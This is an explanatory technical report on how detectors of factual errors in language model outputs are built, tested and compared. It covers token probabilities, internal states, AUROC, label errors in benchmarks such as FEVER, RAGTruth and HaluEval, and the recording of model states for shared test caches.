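# Detecting factual errors in language model outputs: how detectors are tested and compared

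## What counts as a factual error, and the two ways of detecting one

Factual error detection is the task of finding false statements in text produced by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Language models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note that models sometimes invent people or facts, and that they use very certain wording ("definitely") even when they are wrong. Because the wording gives readers little warning of an error, researchers have built automatic detectors.

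These detectors come from two research fields. Fact verification compares a text with outside evidence, such as encyclopedia articles. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces it to work on search engines and fake news. Hallucination detection is a newer field that arose alongside large language models and relies mostly on signals from the model that wrote the text.

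### How a language model writes

A language model works with tokens, which are words or parts of words. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. After "all", the probability of "the" is 0.77. This repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. The program can always pick the most probable token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. If it draws at random, the same question may get a different answer each time the program is run.

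A token probability, in the sense that matters for detectors, is the probability the model gave to a token it actually wrote. Multiplying these numbers gives the probability of a whole answer. For the continuation "all the" the result is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. In general, for an answer of n tokens t₁ to tₙ:

P(answer | question) = P(t₁ | question) × P(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

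This calculation measures how likely the words are as a continuation of the text, without checking the answer against the world. Likely answers are often correct, since a model trained on many pages about Darwin will give "Charles" a high probability after a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*. But probability and correctness don't always match, and the accuracy of a detector built on token probabilities depends on how closely they do.

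To compute these probabilities, the model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The 2025 draft of *Speech and Language Processing* puts the usual number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer computes a new vector for each token, called its hidden state, by combining the token's previous vector with information from earlier tokens. Attention weights determine how much each earlier token contributes. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the weights for "it" are high for "chicken" and "road" because the pronoun could refer to either. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into one score for each token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities.

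Hidden states and attention weights make up most of what researchers call a model's internal states. A small model with 12 layers and 512 numbers per vector computes 12 × 20 × 512 = 122,880 hidden-state numbers for a 20-token answer, none of which the user sees.

### False about the world, or unsupported by a document

A factual error is a statement in a model's output that is false about the world. Unfaithfulness is a different fault, in which the output says something that a document supplied to the model does not support. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set of summaries, gives the example of a passage stating that "water has a smell". A summary saying that water is odorless would be true but unfaithful to the passage, while one that repeated the passage's claim would be faithful but false.

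Real summaries show the same difference. In an example from *Hallucinated but Factual!* (2021), a model added the title "European Commission President" and the first name "Jean-Claude" to a summary. Both were correct, but neither was in the source document. A detector of unfaithfulness should flag these additions, and a detector of factual errors should not, so a test that mixes the two kinds of label will count correct decisions by one of the detectors as mistakes.

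The word "hallucination" has been used for both faults. It entered the field through machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, 2025). As models began to answer questions without any source text, many researchers came to use it for fluent content that is wrong about the world. Jurafsky and Martin also define it this way.

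Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, reject the broader use of "hallucination" and would reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. They describe a model with training data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics. By the end of 2024 the right answer was Paris, so the statement is a factual error, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matches what the model learned. The disagreement is partly about words, but it also points to a difficulty for detectors that use a model's internal signals. Those signals have no obvious reason to look unusual when the model repeats something its training data supported, whereas checking the statement against a recent news article would reveal the error.

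An answer such as "I don't know" is an abstention. It makes no claim, so it is neither correct nor a factual error. Published papers often don't make this distinction clearly. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. Readers of a published detection score should therefore check how the paper treated abstentions, because a detector can score well simply by detecting the words "I'm not sure".

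### Units of judgement

An answer can be partly wrong. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is asked about the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature. It names Haruki Murakami as the winner and adds that his novels explore alienation and surrealism. The description of the novels is true, but the winner was Jon Fosse.

What a detector should report for this answer depends on the unit that the test uses:

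- The whole answer gets one verdict. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, a single false claim is enough to make the answer a hallucination.
- A sentence also gets one verdict, which is no help here, because both claims sit in the same sentence.
- A single claim, sometimes called an atomic fact, is the smallest statement that someone could check separately. The Murakami answer contains at least two.
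- A span is a stretch of words within the text, in this case the name "Haruki Murakami". Some detectors go further and score every token.

Judging smaller units shows a user where the problem lies, but someone has to decide where one claim stops and the next begins. Some claims also can't be settled, so Liu and colleagues allow a claim to be true, false or unknown. Most studies judge whole answers. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for hallucination detectors, does so because smaller units are hard to define consistently across tasks as different as summaries and computer code. However, an answer with one false claim among ten then gets the same label as an answer with ten false claims.

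### Two definitions of a detector

Whatever the unit, a detector gives it a score, and a higher score means that the text is more likely to contain a factual error. Su and colleagues write fact verification as

D(y, E)

where y is the text and E is a set of trusted evidence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a value near 1 means that y conflicts with the evidence. The formula has no place for the author of y. A verifier, meaning a system that does fact verification, treats a politician's speech and a chatbot's answer alike.

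For hallucination detection they write

D(y, x, F, E)

where x is the prompt that led to the text and F stands for signals from the model that wrote it. F can include token probabilities and internal states, or the degree of agreement among several answers to the same prompt. Evidence stays in the formula because a hallucination detector is free to use it, although most do not.

In one example, Su and colleagues asked a model where the theme song from the television show *S.W.A.T.* came from. The model answered that Michel Legrand and Al Burton had composed it, but the correct answer is Barry De Vorzon.

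A verifier first searches a collection such as Wikipedia. A successful search finds a passage that describes "Theme from S.W.A.T." as an instrumental by De Vorzon, performed by the group Rhythm Heritage. The names don't match, so the verifier gives the answer a high error score. If the search finds nothing about the composer, the verifier has no sound basis for a score.

A hallucination detector can work without the encyclopedia. It might use the probabilities of the tokens in "Michel Legrand", on the theory that a model with no firm information spreads its probability over many possible names. Or it might ask the model the same question five more times and check whether the composer changes. Neither signal is proof, because a model that learned a false statement from its training text can repeat it every time with high probability, and both signals will then suggest that the answer is correct.

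The two definitions overlap a good deal, since a hallucination detector that ignores x and F is a verifier. In practice, verifiers can also resemble hallucination detectors. An answer such as "Barry De Vorzon" is not a claim without a question, and the verifiers that Su and colleagues built use both the question and the answer. The fields differ mainly in the source of information they use.

### How much of the model a detector can see

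Recording the signals in F requires enough access to the target model, which is the model whose outputs are being checked. Jurafsky and Martin distinguish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from closed models, which users reach through a website or a programming interface. A tester can record all of the signals from an open-weight model, but the company that runs a closed model decides which ones to return. Li and colleagues sort detectors into three levels based on the access they need.

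| Access | What the detector needs from the model | What it could use for the *S.W.A.T.* answer |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Text only | Further answers to the same question, or the model's own statement of how confident it is |
| Gray-box | Token probabilities as well as text | The probabilities of the tokens in "Michel Legrand" |
| White-box | Internal states | The hidden-state vector at the last token of the answer |

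Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to turn a hidden-state vector into a score. They train it on the vectors of answers known to be right or wrong.

Papers use these labels differently. Su and colleagues, for instance, call methods based on token probabilities "white-box". A black-box detector that compares repeated answers needs more than the text alone, because it has to query the model again. It therefore can't check a paragraph of unknown origin, but a verifier can if it has evidence to compare the paragraph with.

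### Measuring a detector with AUROC

Most studies compare detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one.

Suppose a detector scores six answers. The three wrong ones get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the three correct ones get 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer with 0.9 outscores all three correct answers, while those with 0.6 and 0.3 each outscore two. The wrong answer therefore scores higher in 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 7/9, or about 0.78. A tied pair would count as half.

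To turn scores into decisions, a user picks a threshold and flags every answer that scores above it. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example flags two of the three wrong answers and raises one false alarm. At 0.25, it flags all three, still with one false alarm. The curve in the name plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of correct answers flagged, for every possible threshold. In the example, the area beneath it is again 7/9. Doctors judge diagnostic tests the same way, and the link between the area and this kind of ranking is well known in medicine. *Bayes' theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* credits a 1982 publication by Hanley and McNeil with showing that the area is equivalent to a standard rank statistic.

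An AUROC of 1 means that every wrong answer scores higher than every correct one, and random scores would give 0.5 on average. A value well below 0.5 means that the detector tends to give correct answers higher scores than wrong ones. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving all six numbers in the example would leave the AUROC at 7/9. This allows a verifier's scores to be compared with scores computed from token probabilities, even though the two are on different scales. The same definition works for smaller units, and *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to pairs of tokens.

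### One target, separate tests

Both fields try to predict whether a piece of text contains a factual error, and the same measure can grade them both, but they have mostly worked with different data. Fact verification developed using collections of standalone claims such as FEVER. These claims have no prompt x or model F behind them, so a hallucination detector that needs both cannot run on them. Conversely, a file of questions, model answers and recorded hidden states contains no evidence for a verifier to check the answers against.

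If one detector has an AUROC of 0.80 on FEVER and another has an AUROC of 0.80 on a model's trivia answers, we therefore can't infer which would catch more of the errors in one model's output, or whether they would catch the same ones. Finding out requires running both on the same answers, with the model's signals recorded and a body of evidence available, as Su and colleagues set out to do.

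## Choosing test material: existing benchmarks and what each can test

A benchmark is a published set of labeled test items that different teams can use to test their detectors on the same material. Before using one, a tester needs to know who wrote the text, what unit each label applies to, how the labels were assigned and what a detector must do to score well. In *Mycelium*, a review of hallucination detection benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) treat every published score as depending on both the detector and the benchmark. They consider scores from two benchmarks comparable only if the units, labels, measures and mix of examples are similar enough.

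### Claims for testing verifiers

The best-known benchmark for verifiers is FEVER, which contains 185,445 short claims (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018). Annotators wrote claims from the introductions of popular Wikipedia pages and altered many of them, for instance by negating a claim or swapping one person for another. Annotators who had not seen the source sentence then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or "not enough info". For supported and refuted claims, they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified the label.

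FEVER labels follow strict rules and record only what particular sentences establish. Annotators were told to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough info", even though Wikipedia calls her a Colombian singer, because a person can hold two citizenships. Most readers would call the claim false, so a verifier that applies ordinary common sense can lose points.

To get credit for "supported" or "refuted", a system must also return the right evidence. The first system that Thorne and colleagues built chose the correct label for 50.91% of claims, but only 31.87% when correct evidence was also required. This rule guards against lucky guesses, but it is fair only if the list of acceptable evidence is complete. When expert annotators searched all of Wikipedia for a sample of claims, they found that the regular annotators had recorded only about 72% of the usable sentences. A system could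 therefore cite valid evidence and get no credit. For the public competition described in *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018), the organisers checked the new evidence that competing systems had found and added it to the test set.

Another weakness of FEVER comes from how annotators altered the claims. *Query Rewriting for Effective Misinformation Discovery* (2022) reports a 2019 finding by Schuster and colleagues that most claims containing a negation were labeled refuted. A system that read only the claim could do as well as one that also read the evidence. Anyone testing a verifier on FEVER should also run it without the evidence to see how much of its accuracy remains.

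*AVERITEC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses real claims rather than invented ones, drawing on 4,568 that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each claim, an annotator wrote questions, answered them from web pages published before the claim, and gave a verdict. A second annotator then gave a verdict from those questions and answers alone. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators repeated the work, and the team discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. The team added a fourth label for claims with conflicting evidence and claims that are technically true but leave out important context. When a second group re-annotated 100 claims, agreement on the verdicts was 0.619 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

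In the AVeriTeC benchmark, a correct verdict counts only if the system also found suitable evidence. A program pairs the system's questions and answers with the annotators' and measures how similar the wording is. According to *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a claim scores zero if the similarity is below 0.25, even if the verdict is correct. Two people can check the same claim by asking different questions, so a sound investigation may fall below the cutoff.

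Journalists tend to investigate claims that look false, and 62% of the test claims are refuted, so a system that always answered "refuted" would get that share of the verdicts right before the evidence rule is applied. The test claims date from 2020 and 2021, and current models have learned from text published since then, which may include the fact-checks themselves.

Unlike the previous two benchmarks, LLM-AggreFact, introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024), consists almost entirely of claims that language models wrote while summarising documents or answering questions. Nobody inserted errors on purpose. The benchmark combined ten existing datasets in which each claim comes with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. Because the document is provided, LLM-AggreFact tests only the last step of verification, not the search for evidence. It is also a test of unfaithfulness,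 since a true claim that the document doesn't mention counts as unsupported.

Results on different datasets are hard to compare. *OpenFactCheck* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents software to help with this. One of its three modules, CheckerEval, measures how reliable automatic fact-checkers are on human-labelled data. The choice of evidence also affects the result. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Factuality of Large Language Models Using Multiple Plug-and-Play Fact Sources*, built a system that lets users switch between human-written evidence, web search and a model's own knowledge. They report only moderate consistency with human annotations.

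### Errors in the labels

All of these scores assume that the recorded labels are right. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) checked the labels of 1,749 items from 14 fact-checking datasets, 11 of them from a later version of LLM-AggreFact. They had already removed about 42% of the candidate items because the claim was unclear on its own. For example, a reader can't tell what "this" refers to in "This is not considered overpopulation".

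Four language models then judged the remaining items. The researchers reviewed an item by hand if a model disagreed with the recorded label and three automatic checks found nothing wrong with the model's reasoning. Of the 344 items they reviewed, 117 had the wrong label (6.7% of the whole collection), 159 were ambiguous (9.1%), and in the other 68 the models were wrong. The true number of wrong labels may be higher, because nobody reviewed the items on which the models agreed with the recorded label.

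The problems were concentrated in some datasets. In AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries, the number of claims labelled unsupported fell from 47 to 21 after the corrections and removals. Under the original labels, a verifier that correctly accepted claims wrongly labelled unsupported would have looked too lenient.

The corrections also changed the ranking. MiniCheck, a small model built for verification, had ranked second of nine with a score of 73.4, just ahead of OpenAI's o1 at 72.7. After the corrections it ranked fifth with 81.2, while o1 scored 85.4. Seo and colleagues left the four models that had helped find the errors out of the ranking, but o1 comes from the same company as two of them and may share some of their judgements. Even so, a gap of less than one point on data like this is weak evidence of which verifier is better.

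### Answers from language models

Belikova and Rykov divide hallucination detection benchmarks by how the errors got into the model's output. In natural benchmarks, models do an ordinary task and people look for errors afterwards. In semi-natural ones, the model still makes the errors itself, but researchers make them more likely, for example by withholding a document the model needs. In synthetic benchmarks, a person or program creates the errors deliberately.

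WikiBio-GPT3 is a natural benchmark of biographical passages written by GPT-3. Human annotators rated each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or seriously inaccurate. A tester who needs two classes has to decide how to treat the slightly inaccurate sentences, and this choice will affect the scores. The passages also all come from a single old model.

RAGTruth covers a wider range of text. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), it contains 17,790 responses to 2,965 prompts, from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. The models used source material in each prompt to answer a question, write a summary or turn structured data into prose. Annotators marked every span that contradicted the source or had no basis in it. Like LLM-AggreFact's labels, these record unfaithfulness to the source, which only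 partly overlaps with factual error.

The six models differ greatly in how often they err. In the question-answering part, the share of responses with at least one marked span runs from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for the smallest Llama 2, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Pooling answers from different models can therefore make a detector look better than it is. Given equal numbers of answers from these two models, a detector that only recognised which model wrote each answer, and flagged every Llama answer, would catch 92% of the wrong answers and falsely flag 34% of the correct ones. Its AUROC would be 0.79, although it couldn't tell a right answer from a wrong one by the same model. Pooling the three tasks causes a similar problem, because errors are much more common when models turn data into prose. Testers should therefore report a separate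 score for each model and task.

Researchers have also questioned RAGTruth's labels. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a re-annotation of 408 responses, released as RAGTruth++, raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Under the original labels, each extra span that a detector found would have counted as a false alarm. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for 2,675 responses. They used a language model to check the original labels, and two of the researchers reviewed the 1,546 cases where the model's judgement differed from the label. The revised labels mark 1.68 times as many cases of hallucination as the originals.

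Seo and colleagues had found far fewer problems in RAGTruth. Of the 100 claims they took from it, seven were ambiguous, and the number of supported claims stayed at 50. Both results can be right, because Seo and colleagues checked individual claims, while the RAGTruth++ annotators searched whole responses for anything the first annotators had missed. The tenfold increase may also mean that the RAGTruth++ annotators applied a stricter standard. Yu and colleagues used their revised labels to test their own detector, which is another reason to want an independent check. RAGTruth would be hard to replace, though, because according to *CORTEX* (2026) it is the only public benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents whose human-marked spans are fine enough to test detectors token by token.

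People often disagree about where an error begins and ends. In Mu-SHROOM, several annotators marked the errors in each output, and the organisers kept every annotator's marks. The English test set has 154 outputs, each with about 11 sets of marks. Belikova and Rykov treated one annotator's marks as a detector's output and compared them with the majority view of the others. The overlap (characters marked by both, divided by characters marked by either) averaged only 0.56. A detector with a similar score would do about as well as a person.

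### Errors written on request

HaluEval is a synthetic benchmark. Its question-answering part has 20,000 items, half of them wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was instructed to write. The reasons for using synthetic errors are mostly practical. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to annotate. Researchers who insert errors themselves know where the errors are, and can make new test items when the old ones have leaked into training data.

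A model told to give a wrong answer is doing a different task from one that tries to answer correctly and fails. The wording of its answer may show traces of the instruction. Its internal signals may also differ, since it may well assign a high probability to the correct answer and still write something else. The labels are also uncertain. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* that a model may fail to produce the error it was told to make, and that the supposedly correct answers may contain natural errors that nobody looked for.

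Chen and colleagues tested the same detectors on both kinds of error. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that get flagged. They fine-tuned a detector on each benchmark's own training data, and it scored 0.996 on HaluEval, 0.671 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and 0.663 on TRIVIA+, their own collection of natural errors. Every detector in the study scored above 0.8 on HaluEval and below 0.7 on natural errors.

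This comparison overstates the difference, because F1 falls when errors are rarer. Half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, but the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that only about 18% of the RAGTruth test answers were. The same figures can be converted into rates that don't depend on this mix:

| Detector | HaluEval: wrong answers flagged | HaluEval: correct answers flagged | RAGTruth: wrong answers flagged | RAGTruth: correct answers flagged |
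|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the benchmark | 99% | 0.1% | 70% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to judge | 87% | 24% | 86% | 20% |
| SelfCheckGPT, comparing with answers from GPT-4-mini | 85% | 10% | 94% | 77% |

The prompted judge did no worse on natural errors than on requested ones, and its lower F1 came from the smaller share of wrong answers. But the fine-tuned detector did do worse on natural errors, probably because it had learned to recognise how HaluEval's wrong answers were written, which doesn't help with errors that arose in another way. SelfCheckGPT, which checks for disagreement among several answers, flagged most of the correct RAGTruth answers as well as the wrong ones. Other differences may have contributed. For instance, RAGTruth's source passages are nearly four times as long as HaluEval's.

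Answer length is another possible clue to errors. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that wrong answers tend to be longer than correct ones, and that simple length statistics often matched or beat more sophisticated detectors. A detector is therefore only worth using if it outperforms a word count. The link between length and errors appeared in both HaluEval and ordinary model answers, so switching to natural errors doesn't remove it.

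Some detectors trained on artificial errors also work on real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a detector on peer reviews with inserted errors and tested it on 1,161 real reviews from a machine-learning conference. The detector found all 20 genuine errors annotators had identified, but it also flagged 22.1% of the error-free material, or roughly 250 false alarms if each review counts once. Artificial errors can therefore be useful for training, but they are less suitable for a final test meant to predict how a detector will do on errors that a model makes unprompted.

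### Why one kind of benchmark can't do both jobs

A hallucination detector can't run on a FEVER claim such as "Shakira is Canadian", because an annotator wrote it rather than a language model. The claim has no token probabilities or hidden states, and no original question to ask a model again.

A tester could feed the claim to some model and record what that model computes while processing it. Belikova and Rykov call this an inspector model and note that some detectors based on hidden states can use one. They also warn that its signals differ from those of the original writer, and that papers should report the substitution. FEVER has a further mismatch, because its labels show whether an annotator's sentence is refuted, while the tester wants to know whether a model's signals reveal that model's own mistakes.

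Static benchmarks such as HELM store labelled answers collected from models. Su and colleagues object that the models soon go out of date, as RAGTruth's 2023 line-up already has, and that stored answers can't show how a hallucination detector would perform on a newer model. A verifier needs only the text, but a probe trained on one model's hidden states can't simply be moved to another model, because the new model's vectors may have a different length and will have different contents.

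*LEMON* (2026) uses six models to test a detector based on attention weights, but RAGTruth has human-labelled answers from only three of them. The paper reuses those answers unchanged. For the other three models, it had to generate new answers and use another language model to mark the unsupported spans.

Reusing the older answers was possible because those three models are open-weight. A tester with the prompt and the stored answer can run the text through the model again and recompute its internal states. Testers can't do this for RAGTruth's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers. Repeated-answer detectors also need the original model to test whether its answers are consistent. For the SelfCheckGPT results above, Chen and colleagues drew the comparison answers from newer models, so they measured agreement between models instead.

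Su and colleagues conclude that a benchmark for both kinds of detector should store questions, reference answers and evidence, and that whichever model is under test should generate the answers to be checked. Their UniFact framework works this way. Every new answer then needs a new label, and because human annotation is too slow, a judge model has to supply the labels. Fixed benchmarks have the advantage of human labels and remain a reasonable choice for someone who only wants to compare verifiers.

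| Benchmark | Who wrote the text | Unit and labels | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Annotators, based on Wikipedia | Claim: supported, refuted or not enough info | Verifiers, including their search for evidence |
| AVeriTeC | People whose claims journalists checked | Claim: as in FEVER, plus conflicting evidence | Verifiers that search the web |
| LLM-AggreFact | Mostly language models | Claim: supported by a given document or not | Verifiers that receive the document |
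| WikiBio-GPT3 | GPT-3 | Sentence: accurate, slightly or seriously inaccurate | Sentence-level detection on one old model |
| HaluEval | GPT-3.5, told to write the wrong answers | Whole answer: hallucinated or not | Text-based detectors, on requested errors |
| RAGTruth | Six models from 2023 | Span: four types of unsupported content | Text-based detectors, and white-box ones on its four open-weight models |
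| Mu-SHROOM | Several language models | Span: marks from several annotators | Detectors that locate errors |

### Benchmarks that measure how often models err

Many factuality benchmarks test language models rather than detectors. They give questions to several models and report how often each one is wrong. Their headline figures are easy to confuse with detection results, and they are hard to compare with each other because publishers count different things.

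A "hallucination rate" can mean different things depending on how abstentions are counted. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer 30. Its hallucination rate could be reported as 10% of all questions, 14% of the questions it tried to answer, or 25% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. The last figure can rise when a model becomes more accurate, if its new correct answers are mainly to questions it used to decline. The Open Data Institute avoids some of this confusion by reporting abstentions separately. Its CitizenQuery-UK benchmark has more than 22,000 question-answer pairs generated from British government web pages, and the institute has used it to score 11 models for factuality, frequency of abstention and wordiness.

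Publishers also differ in what they count as a failure. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* reports a 90% chance that a leading chatbot's answer about the 2026 US midterm elections will be flawed. Experts judged 12,542 responses from four chatbots on politics and other subjects. An answer with no factual errors can still count as flawed if it has a clear partisan lean or cites a foreign state-controlled news outlet, so the 90% figure isn't a rate of factual errors.

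The main findings of *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, are more detailed and don't include a single rate. Full Fact's staff put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, but recurring faults included presenting outdated information as current and treating rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

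Answers collected to measure a model's error rate can also be used to test detectors if the publisher releases them with their labels. Chen and colleagues had to leave out FACTS, a benchmark of how well models keep to a supplied document, because its creators hadn't released the answers. According to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, the charity intends to publish its results in full. Those results would still make a narrow test because they would contain repeated answers to the same 22 questions, and a detector could score well by judging the answers to a few of them correctly every day.

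Error rates still help testers estimate how many wrong answers a set of questions will produce. RAGTruth's question-answering part has a little under 1,000 responses from each model. Only about 40 of GPT-4's responses (4.4%) contain an error, compared with nearly 500 of the smallest Llama 2's. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested detectors on 600 newly generated answers from four small models and found that the error rate also varied by subject, with a 37-fold difference between the highest and lowest of three areas. Easy questions and a strong model may produce too few wrong answers to tell one detector from another.

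## Generating answers and recording the model's internal states

To run both kinds of detector on the same answers, a tester has the target model answer a set of questions. The text is easy to keep, but the program discards the token probabilities and hidden states unless the tester has told it to save them. Rerunning an open-weight model can recover many of these values, but only if the input is exactly the same.

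| What to save | Which detectors use it | Can a tester get it later? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt and answer, token by token | All | Only by rerunning the model with identical settings, and not reliably |
| Token probabilities | Gray-box | Yes for an open-weight model, no for most closed ones |
| Hidden states and attention weights | White-box | Yes for an open-weight model, never for a closed one |
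| More answers to the same question | Those that compare repeated answers | While the model is available, but the new answers will differ |
| The version of the evidence collection | Verifiers | Only if someone archived it |

### HELM: Wikipedia passages with saved states

HELM, which is unrelated to Stanford's benchmark of the same name, was one of the first datasets to include saved internal states. Su, Wang and colleagues (2024) described it in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*. They built it with six open models of 6 to 40 billion parameters: GPT-J, OPT, Falcon and three versions of Llama 2. They picked articles at random from a collection of high-quality Wikipedia pages and gave each model an article's title and first sentence to continue. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, received these as the opening of a passage. Chat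 models are also trained to follow instructions, so the researchers asked them to continue the article.

Annotators split the passages into sentences and looked each one up in Wikipedia, then in Google if Wikipedia wasn't enough. They marked a sentence "unverifiable" if neither Wikipedia nor the top 20 search results confirmed it. They ignored opinions and grammatical mistakes, and were not allowed to ask a chatbot. Two people judged every sentence, and the researchers kept only those on which both agreed. This left about 3,400 sentences from 1,224 passages, and 1,494 of those sentences contained a factual error. Dropping the disagreements makes the labels more reliable but removes many of the hard cases, so detectors probably score better on HELM than they would on everything the models wrote.

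The paper describes HELM as including hidden states, attention weights and activations (the outputs of units inside a layer). The project's documentation, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces under *MIND* (2024), describes a more compact set of data and lists no file of attention weights. For each sentence, the files hold the last token's hidden states averaged over all layers, the last layer's hidden states averaged over all tokens, the last layer's activations at the last token, and the probability and entropy at each step. Entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens.

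A single layer's values can't be recovered from an average, so a researcher who wants layer 16 alone has to run the models again. The project includes a script for this, and all six models can still be downloaded. Even so, the files suit MIND, the detector the researchers were testing, better than they suit detectors invented later.

### One format for 17 datasets

HELM has one task, whereas OpenHalDet, by Li and colleagues, covers 17 datasets. These include trivia questions, summaries, mathematics, computer code and requests to use software tools. Each dataset arrives with its own column names and its own way of recording correct answers. A small conversion program for each one puts its items into a common format. The *S.W.A.T.* question from earlier would look like this:

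| Field | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task type | The kind of task, which determines the prompt | Question answering |
| Instruction | Extra directions for the task | Empty |
| Context | A passage, document or list of tools | Empty |
| Question | The main request | Who composed the theme song from *S.W.A.T.*? |
| Choices | The options in a multiple-choice question | Empty |
| Reference answers | Every answer the dataset accepts | Barry De Vorzon |
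| Known wrong answers | Typical mistakes, if the dataset lists them | Empty |

Each item also has a unique identifier and a copy of the original record, so a tester can trace a strange result back to its source.

If the target model is supposed to answer from memory, a test that includes verifiers needs a separate field for evidence that stays out of the prompt. OpenHalDet's context field can hold a retrieved passage, but the program puts that passage in the prompt, so the model reads it before answering.

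The program next builds the prompt from the fields that are filled in. For some tasks it adds instructions, such as telling the model to answer a multiple-choice question with only the letter of the correct option. Single-letter answers are easy to label but hard for some detectors to use, because "B" on its own can't contradict anything. OpenHalDet replaces the letter with the text of the option for one of its detectors, and a verifier would need the same replacement.

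Finally, the program wraps the prompt in the model's chat template, a fixed layout in which special tokens mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Llama and Qwen models have different templates, so they receive the same question as different sequences of tokens.

### One cache for all detectors

For each prompt, Li and colleagues save one main answer, which the detectors must judge. They also draw five more answers at random for detectors that look for disagreement between answers. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, to 1.0. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, while a lower value would favour the most likely tokens. They set top-p to 0.9, so at each step the program keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 0.9 and ignores the rest.

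This second setting affects what the recorded probabilities mean. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33 and "your" 0.15. These add up to 0.92, so the program drops all the other tokens and rescales these three to add up to 1. The probability of "all" becomes 0.44 / 0.92, or about 0.48. Generation software can record probabilities from before or after rescaling. If each step of a 20-token answer were rescaled by the same amount, the probability of the whole answer would be about five times the original. A tester should note which version the file contains and use the same one throughout.

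Programs usually store the logarithms of probabilities, because multiplying many small numbers soon gives a result too small for a computer to represent. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. For "all the", the natural logarithms are −0.82 and −0.26, which add up to −1.08, and converting the sum back to a probability gives the earlier 0.34. OpenHalDet saves a log-probability for each token of the main answer and a total for each of the five extra answers.

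Two of its detectors need the model to rate its own answer. The program sends the answer back to the same model in two separate requests, one for a confidence between 0 and 1 and one for a verdict of correct or incorrect, and saves both replies.

The prompts and answers go into a text file with one line per item. The hidden states go into HDF5 files, a format for large arrays that lets a program load one part without reading the rest. Each vector is stored with the item's identifier, the layer, and the token's position counted from both ends of the answer. Each HDF5 file also includes the model's name, the prompt and generation settings, the rule for selecting layers and tokens, and the time of extraction.

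Detectors later run offline on this cache, each loading only the data that its level of access allows. All of them score the same main answer, and those that need extra answers use the same five, so random variation in the answers can't favor one detector over another. Sharing the extra answers also saves computation. In a test of compute use with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the five extra answers totaled about 224 tokens per question, or more than 2 million tokens for 10,000 questions.

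Some white-box detectors use hidden states that a general cache doesn't include, because the model computes them under an additional prompt or from two contrasting versions of an answer. For these detectors, the program keeps the answer fixed and runs the model over it again.

The software skips any stage whose output file already exists, so finished stages don't have to be rerun after a crash. But it could also keep old answers after a tester has changed the prompt, so each new configuration should have its own folder.

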